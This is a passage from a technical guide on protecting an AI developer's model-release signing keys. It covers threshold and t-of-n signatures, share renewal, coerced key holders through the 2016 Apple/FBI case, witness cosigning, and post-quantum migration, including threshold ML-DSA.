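| File | What it is for | Who signs it | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | Lists the keys and thresholds for all four files | Three of five holders | Six months |
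| Targets | Lists the trusted certificates and public keys | Three of five holders | Six months |
| Snapshot | Keeps the versions of the files consistent | An automatic job | Three weeks |
| Timestamp | Shows that the files are fresh | An automatic job | One week |

An attacker who blocks updates can keep a user on an old list for a week at most. But if the automatic job is down for more than a week, users whose software requires fresh files can't verify anything through Sigstore, even a model that hasn't changed in a year. The same happens if three key holders can't be found before the root expires. Users can't tell whether neglect or an attack caused the error, and those who see it often may turn off the check.

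A longer lifetime gives both the holders and the attacker more time. The other way to give the holders more time is to renew early. Under an older Sigstore playbook, organisers were to schedule the next signing a month before the root expired, which left a month to find missing holders.

A late renewal does no lasting damage. Once three holders sign a new root, users' software accepts it even though the old one has expired. Losing three of the five keys for good would be much worse, because nobody could make a root that existing software accepts, and the project would have to get new software to every user. Davies describes a comparable task, replacing the DNS root's key, as "uniquely complex" because operators all over the world have to update their systems. ICANN's *Proposal for Root Zone KSK Algorithm Rollover* (2026) would take four years, from 2027 to 2030, to replace that key with one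 that uses a different signature algorithm.

### More holders and more ceremonies

Spare holders can cover for absent ones. If our developer goes from 3-of-5 to 3-of-7, the chance that it can sign rises from 0.991 to 0.9998, but the chance of forgery triples to 0.0038, because the attacker can compromise any three of seven holders. Raising *t* to 4 at the same time avoids the added forgery risk.

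Spare holders don't help if they have lost their shares without anyone noticing, which is how the IACR's trustee caused so much trouble. Suppose each of five holders has a 5% chance of losing their share in any year. If the group checks every share annually and replaces the lost ones, the chance that it drops below three shares at some point in five years is about 0.6%. If nobody checks for five years, the chance is about 8%.

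Regular ceremonies make it routine to check that holders still have working keys. Sigstore planned to meet every four months, partly to detect lost devices. According to its *Signing Keys* documentation, Repository Service for TUF, a tool for running The Update Framework, requires every root key holder to use their key during set-up, which reveals any key that never worked. Later, a threshold of holders is enough.

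But attackers can also use a published schedule to learn when the holders will have their tokens out and, for a physical ceremony, where they will be. Holders who sign the same routine renewal for years may stop reading what they sign. Under Sigstore's manual, they are supposed to check that the proposed changes are sensible, but nothing forces them to.

More sites would have helped IANA in 2020, since both of its sites are in the United States. But Davies says that every extra site needs money and staff and gives attackers another place to break into, and that rotating ceremonies among many sites leaves each one idle for longer, so tampering may go unnoticed.

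### Handing shares to a new group

If holders are about to leave, the current group can pass the key to a new group without reassembling it, but must do so while at least *t* of the current holders can still take part.

The earlier 2-of-3 key has the secret 5, shared along the line 5 + 3x modulo 17. When holder 2 is absent, holders 1 and 3 combine their shares, 8 and 14, using the Lagrange weights 10 and 8.

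1. Each multiplies share by weight. Holder 1 gets 10 · 8 = 12 and holder 3 gets 8 · 14 = 10, and these add up to 22 = 5.
2. Each splits that number among the new holders with a fresh random line. Holder 1 draws 12 + 2x, and holder 3 draws 10 + 6x.
3. Each new holder adds up what arrives. New holder 1 receives 14 and 16, which makes 13. New holders 2 and 3 end up with 4 and 12.

The new shares lie on the line 5 + 8x, which has the same secret, 5, at x = 0, so the public key stays the same. The new group can also have a different *t* and *n*. As in distributed key generation, the old holders publish commitments so that the new holders can detect a false value. For example, holder 1's commitment to 12 must equal 10 · *pk*₁, where *pk*₁ = 8·*B* is the public key for holder 1's old share.

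An old share can't be usefully combined with a new one. Old holder 1 and new holder 2 would compute 2 · 8 + 16 · 4 = 80 = 12 instead of 5. A thief who steals one share before the handover and another after it can't use them together, so some groups renew their shares regularly even when the members stay the same.

Because the old shares still work with each other, at least three of the five old holders in a 3-of-5 group must delete theirs so that the old shares can't be used to sign. The new group can't check whether they have, and a deleted share may survive in a backup.

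With a t-of-n signature check, the old group signs a new list of keys instead. In the Sigstore discussion about YubiKeys, jku warned that replacing three or more keys at once needs signatures from both the old and the new keys, which the project's software probably didn't fully support. Replacing one or two at a time would be simpler. Old software can also fail to read a new list. Before one update of its root, Sigstore had to ask users of version 1 of Cosign, its signing tool, to upgrade, and its Rust library needed a fix.

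### Recovery keys

A group can also keep an offline recovery key to use only if it loses too many key holders. Sigstore's root keys serve this purpose for the rest of the project, since their holders keep them offline and can use them to replace the keys of the certificate authority or the log. No higher key can replace the root keys, and according to Sigstore's threat model, administrators who lose control of the root can't recover.

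A single recovery key would undo much of the benefit of splitting the main one. If a thief has a 1% chance of getting it, the chance of forgery for our 3-of-5 group rises from about 0.1% to about 1.1%. Davies considered having operators install a standby key for the DNS root in advance. IANA would have to store it away from the main key so that one disaster couldn't destroy both, but a cheaper site might not protect it well enough. He also asked how IANA would hold a ceremony there when the key was needed. If the developer splits the recovery key as well, it needs another group of holders, who have even less to do and are easier to lose touch with.

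## When key holders are coerced

A coerced key holder can help sign a false release, which is a different problem from the delay an absent holder can cause. Signatures made under coercion are as valid as willing ones, so no verifier can filter them out. Our developer can only make them harder to obtain, ensure that other people see them, or limit the damage one can do.

### The order to Apple

The best-known attempt to compel a signature was in 2016. The FBI had a warrant to search an iPhone used by one of the attackers who killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. It didn't know the passcode, and the phone could erase its data after ten wrong guesses. The FBI couldn't install software to remove that limit, because iPhones run only software that Apple has signed.

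In *Order Compelling Apple, Inc. to Assist Agents in Search* (2016), Judge Sheri Pym of the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California ordered Apple to help the FBI search a locked phone. She suggested that Apple provide a signed software file that would disable the phone's auto-erase function, let the FBI enter passcode guesses by computer, and remove the delays between guesses. The file would run in the phone's memory without changing its stored data, and would include the phone's unique identifier so that it couldn't run on any other phone. Apple could load the file at its own site and give the FBI remote access.

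Pym acted under the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets federal courts issue orders they need to do their work. The U.S. government (2016) argued that courts keep this power unless Congress specifically takes it away, and that courts had already made telephone companies program their computers to trace calls. Apple had estimated that the work would take six to ten employees two to four weeks. The government thought this was a small burden for a company with more than 100,000 employees, and offered to pay.

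Apple (2016) replied that the Act only fills gaps in court procedure and that Congress had declined to grant the power the FBI wanted. It also invoked the constitutional rights to free speech and due process. MacRumors' *Apple Files Official Motion to Vacate Court Order* (2016) reports Apple's warning that a later order might make the company turn on a phone's microphone or camera for surveillance.

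The government correctly said the file would be harmless even if someone stole it, because changing the identifier to suit another phone would invalidate Apple's signature. A signature on a model's manifest gives the same protection. But the mathematics does not stop a government from demanding a signature for a second identifier. Apple quoted the FBI's director, who had told Congress that the question went "far beyond phones or far beyond any case".

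Freedom to Tinker's *Apple/FBI* (2016), a post by a computer scientist who supported Apple, applies the free-speech argument to the signature itself. It argues that a digital signature is a form of signature, and that a government can't make anyone sign a statement they don't believe. It quotes a law professor, Richards, who doubted that all code deserves protection as speech but thought Apple might win on the signature, because certifying a security update as genuine when it wasn't would force the company to lie to people who trusted it. He called the law on this point "underdeveloped".

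A reader of the post disagreed, comparing Apple's signature to a hostage's statement on video. The reader argued that everyone knew about the order, so nobody would take the signature for Apple's opinion, and Apple would only be producing bytes to open a machine. The reader conceded that it would be different if people relied on the signature to decide whom to trust. People do use a model's signature that way, so the hostage comparison would be weaker for our developer, and it fails altogether if the order is secret.

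The government also said in a footnote that it could have demanded Apple's source code and signing key, but had thought Apple would like that less. It cited a 2014 appeal ruling that upheld penalties against a company for disobeying an order that included handing over a private encryption key. Elsewhere in the filing, it called Apple's source code and signature "the keys to the kingdom". Schneier, in *Another FBI Filing on the San Bernardino iPhone Case*, read the footnote as a threat and compared it with the FBI's demand for the master key of Lavabit, an encrypted email service.

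In a separate New York case, federal magistrate judge Orenstein (2016) refused to make Apple bypass a phone's passcode and rejected the government's reading of the Act. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re Search of an Apple iPhone*, the government asked on 21 March to postpone the California hearing, and a week later said it had got into the phone without Apple. Pym cancelled her order the next day. The California case therefore left open whether a US court can compel a company to sign software, whether that would be compelled speech, and whether the government could take the signing key instead.

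Public cases are also a poor guide to how often this happens. CITP Blog's *Apple, FBI, and Software Transparency* notes that the FBI could have sought the order under seal, as it had with earlier demands to Apple and Lavabit. Apple reportedly asked for secrecy this time, but the FBI preferred publicity.

The order required Apple to use its key, so keeping the key in hardware would not have helped. Dividing the key among five Apple employees would not have helped either, because the order bound the company that employed them all.

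### What the coercer gains

In our developer's 3-of-5 group, a coercer who reaches only one or two holders can neither make a false signature nor block a real one. But a frightened holder may not tell anyone that a share was stolen, and the coercer then needs only one or two more shares to have the whole key.

If three holders sign once under pressure, the coercer gets a signature on one false message and can use it against any number of victims. A Schnorr signature doesn't reveal the key, so the coercer has to return to the holders for each new message. The developer can withdraw a false model, but a false list of trusted keys could put the coercer's own key on users' machines, and then the coercer would never need the holders again.

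If three holders hand over their shares, the coercer can sign anything. With a threshold signature, the coercer can also calculate everyone else's share. In the earlier 2-of-3 example, holder 1 had 8 and holder 3 had 14. The line through those points has slope (14 − 8) / (3 − 1) = 3, so holder 2's share is 8 + 3 = 11. The coercer can now produce signature shares in holder 2's name, so the group can't rely on signature shares to prove who took part. With a t-of-n signature check, the coercer gets only the three keys the holders gave up and can't impersonate the other two holders.

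Renewing the shares no longer helps at this point, because the coercer has the private key itself. The developer needs a new public key and has to get it to every user. As with any stolen key, the only old signatures that can still be trusted are those that a trusted timestamp or log entry shows were made before the theft.

A coercer may approach the holders one at a time over several months, and each may believe they are the only one. Once the third hands over their share, the result is the same as if all three had done so on one day.

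Finally, the coercer may target a certificate authority or a log operator instead of the key holders. If the developer signs through Sigstore, a coerced certificate authority could issue a certificate in the developer's name to someone else, but the developer can catch this by monitoring the log. A coerced log operator can't sign for the developer but can hide entries or misreport times. Sigstore acknowledges that an operator could forge timestamps fairly easily over short periods. If both cooperate with the coercer, the person being deceived may be the only one who ever sees the false certificate.

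The table assumes that the developer has taken no special precautions except where a row mentions one.

| What the coercer has | False signatures | Would anyone notice? | Who took part? | Earlier signatures | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One or two holders of five | None | Only if a holder speaks up | No signature to examine | Valid | Renew the shares and replace the holders |
| Three holders who sign once | One | If a log records it and someone looks | A t-of-n check shows the three keys; a threshold signature shows nothing | Valid | Withdraw that release |
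| Three holders' shares | Unlimited | As above, for each signature | A t-of-n check shows whose keys leaked; a threshold signature shows nothing | Valid if independently dated before the handover | New public key for every user |
| Three shares taken over months, without renewal | Unlimited after the third | As above | As above | As above | As above |
| Three shares taken over months, with renewal in between | None | Only if a holder speaks up | No signature to examine | Valid | The next renewal |
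| The certificate authority | Yes, if the developer signs through a login | If the developer watches the log | The certificate points to the authority | Valid | Replace the authority's key |
| The log operator | None | If someone compares two versions of the log | The conflicting versions point to the operator | Valid, but recent dates are doubtful | Replace the log's key |
| The authority and the log | Yes, if the developer signs through a login | Only if the victim's copy reaches someone else | Both, if it does | Valid, but recent dates are doubtful | Replace both keys |

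### Renewing shares against a patient coercer

*Proactive secret sharing* (Herzberg, Jarecki and colleagues, 1995) proposes that holders renew their shares at regular intervals without changing the secret, so a coercer has to reach enough holders within one interval. *Efficient Dynamic-Resharing "Verifiable Secret Sharing" Against Mobile Adversary* (Alon, Galil and Yung, 1995) considers an attacker who may eventually control every holder, but only a limited number in any one period.

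The simplest way to renew the shares is for each holder to share out a zero. For example, the key with secret 5 is shared as 8, 11 and 14, the values of 5 + 3x modulo 17 at x = 1, 2 and 3. Each holder picks a random line through the origin and sends each of the others their point on it.

| | To holder 1 | To holder 2 | To holder 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holder 1 draws 2x | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Holder 2 draws 7x | 7 | 14 | 21 = 4 |
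| Holder 3 draws 4x | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| Old share | 8 | 11 | 14 |
| New share (sum) | 21 = 4 | 37 = 3 | 36 = 2 |

The new shares lie on 5 + 16x. Holders 1 and 3 compute 10 · 4 + 8 · 2 = 56 = 5 (mod 17), as before, so the public key stays the same and users notice nothing. A share stolen before the renewal can't be combined with one stolen after it, just as with a handover to a new group.

A dishonest holder could change the secret and make the key unusable by choosing a line that doesn't pass through zero. To prevent this, each holder publishes a commitment to their slope. Holder 1 publishes *A* = 2·*B*, and holder 3 checks that the 6 she received satisfies 6·*B* = 3·*A*. Only a line through zero passes this check for every holder.

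If each holder has a 5% annual risk of being coerced, the same rate as in the example of lost shares, yearly renewal again cuts the five-year chance of three being coerced from about 8% to about 0.6%. Monthly renewal cuts it to about 0.005%, if the coercer has to start again each time and reaches the holders independently. Renewal does not protect against a government that can summon three holders at the same time.

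The holders also have to erase their old shares, including backups, as a departing group must. If renewal is frequent, absent holders are more likely to miss a round, and their shares then won't work with the renewed ones until the other holders help update them.

Nikov, Nikova and Preneel (2007), in *On Proactive Verifiable Secret Sharing Schemes*, present two types of attack on renewal by sharing zeros, in a setting where security can't depend on a computation being too hard for the attacker. They also conclude that neither this method nor re-sharing the old shares is secure against an attacker who moves from holder to holder. The published commitments in the example do depend on such a computation, but a group should still choose a renewal protocol with a security proof for its own setting.

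### Witnesses who must see every signature

Renewal doesn't help if the coercer can compel the developer itself, as the FBI tried to compel Apple. The developer can still ensure that nobody can use a compelled signature in secret.

An ordinary log doesn't guarantee that others will see a coerced entry, because a coerced operator can sign a second version of the log that contains the extra entry and show it only to the victim. The two versions have different Merkle roots, so comparing them would expose the operator, but the victim needs a way to reach someone who has the other version. CITP Blog notes that the FBI could have prevented this comparison by keeping the iPhone offline. A hostile internet provider can also block the comparison, and a backdoored program can switch it off as soon as it runs. For website certificates, coercing one certificate authority and two log operators is enough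 to carry out this attack.

Syta, Tamas and colleagues (2015), in *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning*, move the check to the time of signing. The developer names a large group of independent witnesses, such as customers, universities and rival companies. Users' software comes with the witnesses' public keys as well as the developer's, and rejects any release that too few witnesses have cosigned. A cosignature means that the witness has seen the statement, not that the witness approves of it.

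With a few witnesses, the developer could attach a separate signature from each. For thousands, Syta and colleagues designed CoSi, which combines the cosignatures into one:

1. The developer announces a signing round, usually with the manifest.
2. Each witness picks a random nonce and returns a commitment to it. The developer adds the commitments together.
3. The developer hashes the total with the manifest to get a challenge, and sends it to every witness.
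4. Each witness answers with a number computed from its nonce, its private key and the challenge. The sum of these numbers completes the signature.

Anyone can check the combined signature against the sum of the witnesses' public keys. Each witness has its own key, whereas signers in FROST hold shares of one key. If some witnesses are missing, the signature lists them and the user's software leaves their public keys out of the sum. Each user can therefore see who cosigned and set their own threshold.

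The messages travel through a tree of witnesses, each of which adds up the answers from those below it. In a test with a 200-millisecond round trip between machines, 8,192 witnesses cosigned in about two seconds. Collecting separate signatures became impractical beyond about 256 witnesses, and a threshold Schnorr scheme beyond about 32. The combined signature is under 100 bytes when nearly everyone takes part, and with 8,000 witnesses it never exceeds about a kilobyte. A two-second delay is negligible for a model release, but a developer that signs every output would need to have the outputs cosigned in batches.

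Each witness has to prove that it knows its private key. Otherwise a dishonest witness could announce the public key *x*·*B* − *X*₁, where *X*₁ is another witness's key. The two keys add up to *x*·*B*, so the dishonest witness, who knows *x*, could sign for both. The 2015 design also gives each witness a single nonce and has nothing like FROST's binding factor. A coerced developer could therefore open many sessions at once and forge cosignatures by the method described earlier for FROST without that factor, so a new system of this kind needs a similar fix.

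The threshold has to be high enough that two separate groups of witnesses can't sign conflicting releases. With ten witnesses and a threshold of five, a coerced developer could show one manifest to five of them and a different manifest to the other five. With a threshold of seven, any two groups of seven share at least four witnesses, so at least one honest witness sees both versions even if three witnesses are dishonest.

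Suppose a government makes our developer sign a backdoored copy of its June model for one customer. The witnesses see two manifests labelled "June". If the government has the developer call the second one "June-b", the witnesses see a release that only that customer can download. Neither observation proves there is a backdoor, and a witness who has only the hash can't look for one, but journalists and security researchers would know which release to ask about.

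Witness cosigning works best for open-weight models, where a secret release would stand out. If the developer also trains private versions for hundreds of business customers, one more private manifest attracts no attention. Witnesses also can't spot a subtle backdoor in the version that everybody downloads. And since the developer chooses the witnesses, a coercer might make it replace them with ones that will cooperate. Syta and colleagues assume that the list of witnesses changes slowly, over years, and reaches users through software updates. Opening the list to anyone would be worse, since an attacker could join under thousands of names.

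If iPhones had required cosignatures in 2016, the witnesses' job would have been to record and cosign Apple's special file. The FBI would still have got into the phone, and the public already knew about the file. Cosigning would make more difference to an order under seal, because the public would not already know about it.

### Finding out who signed or leaked

Boneh and Komlo's hybrid scheme has a tracing key that lets investigators find out who signed a bad release, but whoever holds that key needs oversight. *Threshold Signatures with Private Accountability via Secretly Designated Witnesses* argues that nothing in the original design restrains tracing, and adds hidden witnesses to the scheme. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023) propose a decentralised version in *Decentralized Threshold Signatures with Dynamically Private Accountability*.

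The objection is serious where coercion is the threat, because a government that obtains the tracing key can identify who signed each past release and so knows whom to coerce. Splitting the tracing key helps, but it adds another group of holders who may be absent or coerced themselves. The developer also needs tracing to keep working when shares change. *Accountable Threshold Signatures with Proactive Refresh* (Boneh, Partap and Rotem, 2022) addresses this problem.

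A holder may also leak a share without signing anything. In *Traceable Secret Sharing*, Boneh, Partap and Rotem (2024) consider a few servers that offer their shares for sale. With ordinary sharing, nothing links a leaked share to its seller, so servers can sell without fear of being identified. A traceable scheme lets the secret's owner prove which servers leaked their shares.

The seller may hide the share inside a program that takes in the missing shares and returns the secret. A simple case shows how testing the program can give the seller away. Suppose someone sells a program that contains one share of the 2-of-3 key. The owner feeds it holder 3's share, 14, and gets 5. Then she feeds it 15 instead:

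- If the program contains holder 1's share, the answer rises by holder 3's Lagrange weight, which is 8 when she works with holder 1.
- If it contains holder 2's share, the answer rises by 15, because holder 3's weight is different when she works with holder 2.

The answer is 13, a rise of 8, so the leak came from holder 1. Real schemes must also handle programs that contain several shares or sometimes give wrong answers, and must stop the owner from framing an innocent holder. *Information-Theoretic Strong Traceable Secret Sharing Schemes* (Farràs and Guiot, 2026) describes recent extensions to rules more complicated than t-of-n. A group might want such a rule to require, say, holders from two different countries.

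Tracing deters holders who might take a bribe and shows the group which holder to replace. It is much less useful against a government, which has no reason to sell a program that anyone can test. The evidence is also the same whether a holder sold the share or gave it up under threat, so a group that plans to punish leaks should first decide how to treat holders who were coerced.

### Separate keys and quick withdrawals

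Some coercion will succeed, so the developer should make sure that no single key can do everything. In *Survivable Key Compromise in Software Update Systems*, Samuel, Mathewson and colleagues (2010) found that existing update systems had little or no defence against a stolen key. Key compromises had already put millions of users' machines at risk.

The remedy in The Update Framework is to give each job its own keys. Our developer might divide them like this:

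| Key | What a coercer could do with it | Who could undo the damage |
|---|---|---|
| Freshness key, used by an automatic job | Hide a new withdrawal from a user whose network the coercer controls, until the next file expires | Root holders |
| Release key for one family of models | Sign false models in that family | Withdrawal group, then root holders |
| Withdrawal key | Block good releases | Root holders |
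| Root key | Replace all the other keys | Nobody, short of sending users new software |

If separate keys sign releases and the list of trusted keys, three coerced holders of a release key can sign a false model but not a new list. The damage is then limited to one release, which the developer can withdraw by publishing its hash.

The developer can also require fewer holders to withdraw a release than to sign one. If signing takes three of five holders and withdrawing takes two, the two holders a coercer missed can still cancel a false release. But two coerced holders can cancel a good one. That is usually less harmful than leaving a false release in place, because users can keep running the previous model for a few days. The exception is when the cancelled release was an urgent security fix.

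Withdrawing a release also requires someone to speak, so if a court forbids all five key holders from mentioning the order, the two who didn't sign may be breaking the law by cancelling the release. An outside group that monitors the log can raise the alarm without having received the order.

### Holders in several countries

People often recommend placing key holders in different countries, as Soatok did for open-source projects. This advice is sound only if no single authority has power over *t* or more holders and the company cannot replace holders on its own.

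The first condition applies the rule for device makers to governments. If two holders are in the United States, two in Germany and one in Japan, no country has three. But any two of those countries together have at least three, and friendly governments often help each other with investigations, so the developer should count allies together. It should also consider where holders travel and who employs them, not just where they live.

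The second condition is harder to meet. The order in California went to Apple, not to a particular engineer. If our developer is a US company and can replace its German holders with Americans, a US court could order it to do so. The court could also order the company to send users new software with a different public key, so that the old holders' signatures would no longer be needed. Foreign holders protect users only if the holders don't work for the developer, and if the users' software either comes from somebody else or won't accept a new key without the old holders' signatures.

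Using independent key holders has drawbacks. A rival company or a foreign university that can refuse a bad order can also refuse to sign an urgent security fix, or take a week to answer. Spreading holders across more countries also means more governments can order a holder not to sign. And a company that makes itself unable to obey a court order may get little sympathy. The government argued that Apple's burden came largely from Apple's own decision to sell a "nearly warrant-proof phone", and the penalties in the 2014 ruling suggest that refusing to hand over a key can be costly.

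The developer can answer that it split the key to stop thieves, and that courts don't usually require a company to give up sound security. That answer is stronger if the arrangement existed before any order arrived and the developer announced it. For most developers, an easier compromise is to keep the signing holders inside the company and recruit the witnesses abroad. Releases can continue if a witness disappears, as long as enough others remain, and a court in one country can't easily silence all of them.

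### Whether to hide the signers

A threshold signature hides who signed, so a government or gang can't identify the signers and punish them. This is a serious advantage for an open-source developer living under a hostile government.

Hiding which members signed often protects them less than it seems to. Many groups, such as Sigstore, publish their members' names for good reasons, and a coercer who knows every name can threaten every member. The coercer can also ask one holder who else signed. Hiding the signers is most useful when the group also keeps its membership secret, but that secrecy gives users less reason to trust the group.

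Hiding the signers also hurts the honest key holders. If a false release appears under a 3-of-5 threshold signature, all five holders are under suspicion, and the two who refused can't prove it unless the group kept good records. A t-of-n check clears those two immediately because it shows which keys signed. Naming the other three could punish people who had no choice, but coerced holders may also want someone to notice, and a visible key gives colleagues a reason to ask whether they are all right.

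A company whose key holders are employees backed by its lawyers gains more from knowing who signed than from hiding it, so our developer should probably use a t-of-n check for its releases. A volunteer project with members under hostile governments has more reason to hide who signed. If it does, it should keep its own signing records somewhere those governments can't reach.

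## When the signature algorithm weakens

Someone who can solve the mathematics behind a signature doesn't need to reach the key holders, as a thief or coercer would. In the earlier 2-of-3 example, the private key was 5, and everyone had the public key, the point 5·*B*. A person who could work back from 5·*B* to 5 could sign alone without any shares, even if every holder kept their share in hardware.

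Checking t of n separate signatures is only slightly safer than checking one if all the holders use the same algorithm. In a 3-of-5 scheme, the attacker has to solve three problems of the same kind instead of one. Sigstore's short-lived keys don't help, because the public key stays in a public log and an attacker could use it to compute the discarded private key years later.

### Signatures that rest on elliptic curves and RSA

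Nearly all signatures in use depend on one of two problems being hard to solve. Schnorr and ECDSA signatures are safe while nobody can work back from *x*·*B* to *x* on an elliptic curve. RSA signatures are safe while nobody can find the two prime numbers whose product is part of the public key. A large enough quantum computer would solve both problems. Nobody is known to have such a computer yet, but one may arrive in the coming decade, according to *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Vought, 2026), a memo from the White House budget office to US agencies.

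| Signature | Usual algorithm |
|---|---|
| Model signed through Sigstore | ECDSA on the P-256 curve |
| Entry in Sigstore's log | ECDSA |
| FROST signature for Ed25519 software | Schnorr on an elliptic curve |
| Content Credentials on a photo | ECDSA, Ed25519 or RSA |
| AMD attestation report | ECDSA on the P-384 curve |

The hashes in a manifest are much safer. Even with a quantum computer, the best known search for a second file with the same SHA-256 hash would take about 2^128 steps.

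The US standards agency NIST published two replacement signature algorithms in 2024. ML-DSA relies on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. SLH-DSA relies only on hash functions, but its signatures are larger.

### The lattice papers of 30 November 2026

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers on lattice problems, with results that an unreleased Claude model had found. The main paper gives a quantum algorithm for some structured lattice problems, including variants of the problem behind ML-DSA. The algorithm runs in quasi-polynomial time, so its work grows much more slowly with key size than that of earlier attacks, and for very large keys it would take less work than they do.

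At real key sizes, the new attack needs more computation than older attacks, which are also impractical. IBM's Vadim Lyubashevsky belongs to the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of 21 cryptographers who assessed the papers. He says in ITPro's *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC* that even 2^1000 quantum operations would fall well short of what the attack needs against the weakest version of ML-DSA.

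In a statement reprinted in thezvi's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, Anthropic said the results lower its long-term confidence in structured lattices, on which ML-DSA relies. The other three papers raise its confidence in unstructured lattices. The review group advised organisations to keep moving to post-quantum algorithms, because a quantum computer could break the old algorithms with far fewer resources. It also recommended combining algorithms that rely on different mathematics.

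Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), from earlier in the year, gives that advice some support. It describes an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a candidate post-quantum signature, before anyone had put it into production.

### The undisclosed findings behind the warnings of 2 December

On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". These discoveries are separate from the lattice papers, which concern the replacement algorithms. The NSA called the discoveries, together with quantum computing, a "significant threat". It also said that day, in a joint statement with the Office of the National Cyber Director and the cybersecurity agency CISA, that recent AI advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat".

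The two statements that ITPro's *Confused by warnings?* presents as a disagreement can both be true. An attack might be too expensive to use widely and still be worth a government's money against one valuable key. Mozilla's engineers assume something like this in *Accelerating our post-quantum transition*. They write that nobody has told them the details, but they understand there has been a substantial advance in "classical" attacks, which need no quantum computer, on at least one widely used system. They call the result an "immediate but narrow threat" to high-value targets. The signing key of a popular model could be such a target.

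| | Papers of 30 November | Findings behind the warnings of 2 December |
|---|---|---|
| Systems affected | Structured lattices, used by ML-DSA | Unnamed systems in current use |
| Attacker's equipment | A quantum computer | Ordinary computers, as Mozilla understands it |
| What is public | The full papers, with computer-checked proofs | That the findings exist |
| Official view of the danger | No practical threat to ML-DSA | Not "immediate and widespread", but "significant" |

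The agencies have not published the method, its cost or the names of the affected algorithms. *Google, Mozilla move to ditch widely used cryptographic standard after NSA warning* (2026) reports that the Financial Times named OpenAI and Anthropic as the companies behind the discoveries, and that several cryptographers suspect the P-256 curve is affected. Nadim Kobeissi, interviewed for the article, saw no sign that browser makers believe a practical break of P-256 exists. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, said in WPXI's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems* that his company had received a briefing and that it was "a big deal".

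The browser makers have acted on the suspicion. Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* announces that from 15 March 2027 Chrome intends to stop trusting certificate authorities whose keys use P-256. The rule applies to websites rather than models, but Sigstore also uses P-256 by default. Mozilla doesn't believe P-384 or RSA-4096, which protect most Firefox updates, are at immediate risk. Our developer could therefore move to P-384 as a stopgap, although a quantum computer would break that too.

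### The deadlines

The main US deadlines come from the White House's executive order of 22 June 2026, *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026). The Federal Register, the government's official journal, prints it as Executive Order 14412, but the White House website numbers the same text 14409. The safer number to cite is 14412, which the joint statement of 2 December also uses, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026).

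| Who | What | By when |
|---|---|---|
| US agencies, for their most important systems | Post-quantum key exchange | 31 December 2030 |
| US agencies, for the same systems | Post-quantum signatures | 31 December 2031 |
| US agencies, for remaining systems | Full migration | 2035 |
| Some US government contractors, under a rule still to be proposed | NIST's standards, including the post-quantum ones | 31 December 2030 |
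| UK organisations, as advice | Highest-priority migration | Start of 2031 |
| UK organisations, as advice | Full migration | 2035 |

The agencies' deadlines don't cover national security systems. MeriTalk reports that the NSA wants owners of those systems to begin with firmware signatures and hardware roots of trust, because these can be impossible to change after purchase. The order sets no deadline for an AI developer that sells nothing to the government.

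The dates may change. Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography* reports that on 3 December NIST reaffirmed its confidence in ML-DSA and promised a faster timetable for retiring the old algorithms, without giving new dates. NIST had finished its previous transition plan only five weeks earlier, according to FedScoop's *Federal agencies should take these steps before migrating to PQC*.

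### Why ML-DSA is hard to split

A developer that splits its key with FROST can't simply replace the algorithm underneath. In simplified form, an ML-DSA private key consists of two lists of small numbers, *s*₁ and *s*₂. The public key is a large table *A* and the value *t* = *A*·*s*₁ + *s*₂. To sign a message *m*, a single signer does the following:

1. Pick a random mask *y* from a limited range and compute *w* = *A*·*y*.
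2. Round *w* and hash the result with *m* to get a challenge *c*.
3. Compute *z* = *y* + *c*·*s*₁.
4. Publish *c* and *z* if they pass two safety tests, or else discard everything and start again.

The verifier computes *A*·*z* − *c*·*t*, which equals *w* − *c*·*s*₂. Because *c*·*s*₂ is small, the result normally rounds to the same value as *w*, so it gives the same challenge.

In FROST the nonce can be any number up to a huge limit, so it masks the key share completely. In ML-DSA the verifier rejects signatures with a large *z* to prevent forgery, so the mask must be small. But Shamir shares of a small secret are usually large, and a small mask can't hide them.

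**Rejected attempts.** Suppose *z* = *y* + *c*·*s*₁, where *y* lies between −10 and 10 and *c*·*s*₁ lies between −2 and 2. If *z* is 12, anyone who sees it learns that *c*·*s*₁ is 2. The signer therefore publishes *z* only when it lies between −8 and 8, where every value is equally likely whatever the secret. A real signer needs four or five attempts on average and keeps the failed ones secret. In a group, holders have to exchange information before they know whether an attempt will pass. If each of three holders tested their own part and passed one time in five, all three would pass only once in 125 attempts.

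Suppose three holders have the values 54, 54 and 38, and the algorithm rounds their total, *w*, to the nearest ten. The total is 146, which rounds to 150. If the holders round first, they get 50 + 50 + 40 = 140, which gives the wrong challenge. If they exchange the exact values instead, *w* = 146 becomes public. If the verifier's formula then gives 144, anyone can subtract and find that *c*·*s*₂ is 2. An attacker can recover the private key from such differences.

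### Mithril, Quorus and TALUS

NIST lists three proposals for threshold ML-DSA, and each takes a different route. All three aim for signatures that ordinary ML-DSA software accepts.

Mithril avoids large shares by cutting the key into many small pieces and giving copies of each piece to several holders. For a 3-of-5 rule there are ten pieces, one for every pair of holders, and each piece goes to the three people outside that pair. Any three holders together have all ten pieces, while any two lack exactly one. The number of pieces grows quickly, from 10 for 3-of-5 to 167,960 for 10-of-20, and the holders' masks also have to fit within one signature's size limit. Mithril is therefore meant for groups of up to six holders. It takes three rounds of messages and runs several attempts in parallel so that one is likely to pass. If a round trip between holders takes 200 milliseconds, the messages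 alone take 0.6 seconds.

Quorus uses secure multiparty computation, a way for several parties to calculate with numbers that none of them can see. The holders add their masks, run the safety tests and round *w* while everything stays hidden, and failed attempts reveal nothing useful. This scales to larger groups but needs more communication. The more efficient protocols of this type also assume that most participants in a session are honest. If two of the developer's five holders are coerced, they outnumber the honest one in any session of three that includes them both. Guarding against them would require all five to join every session.

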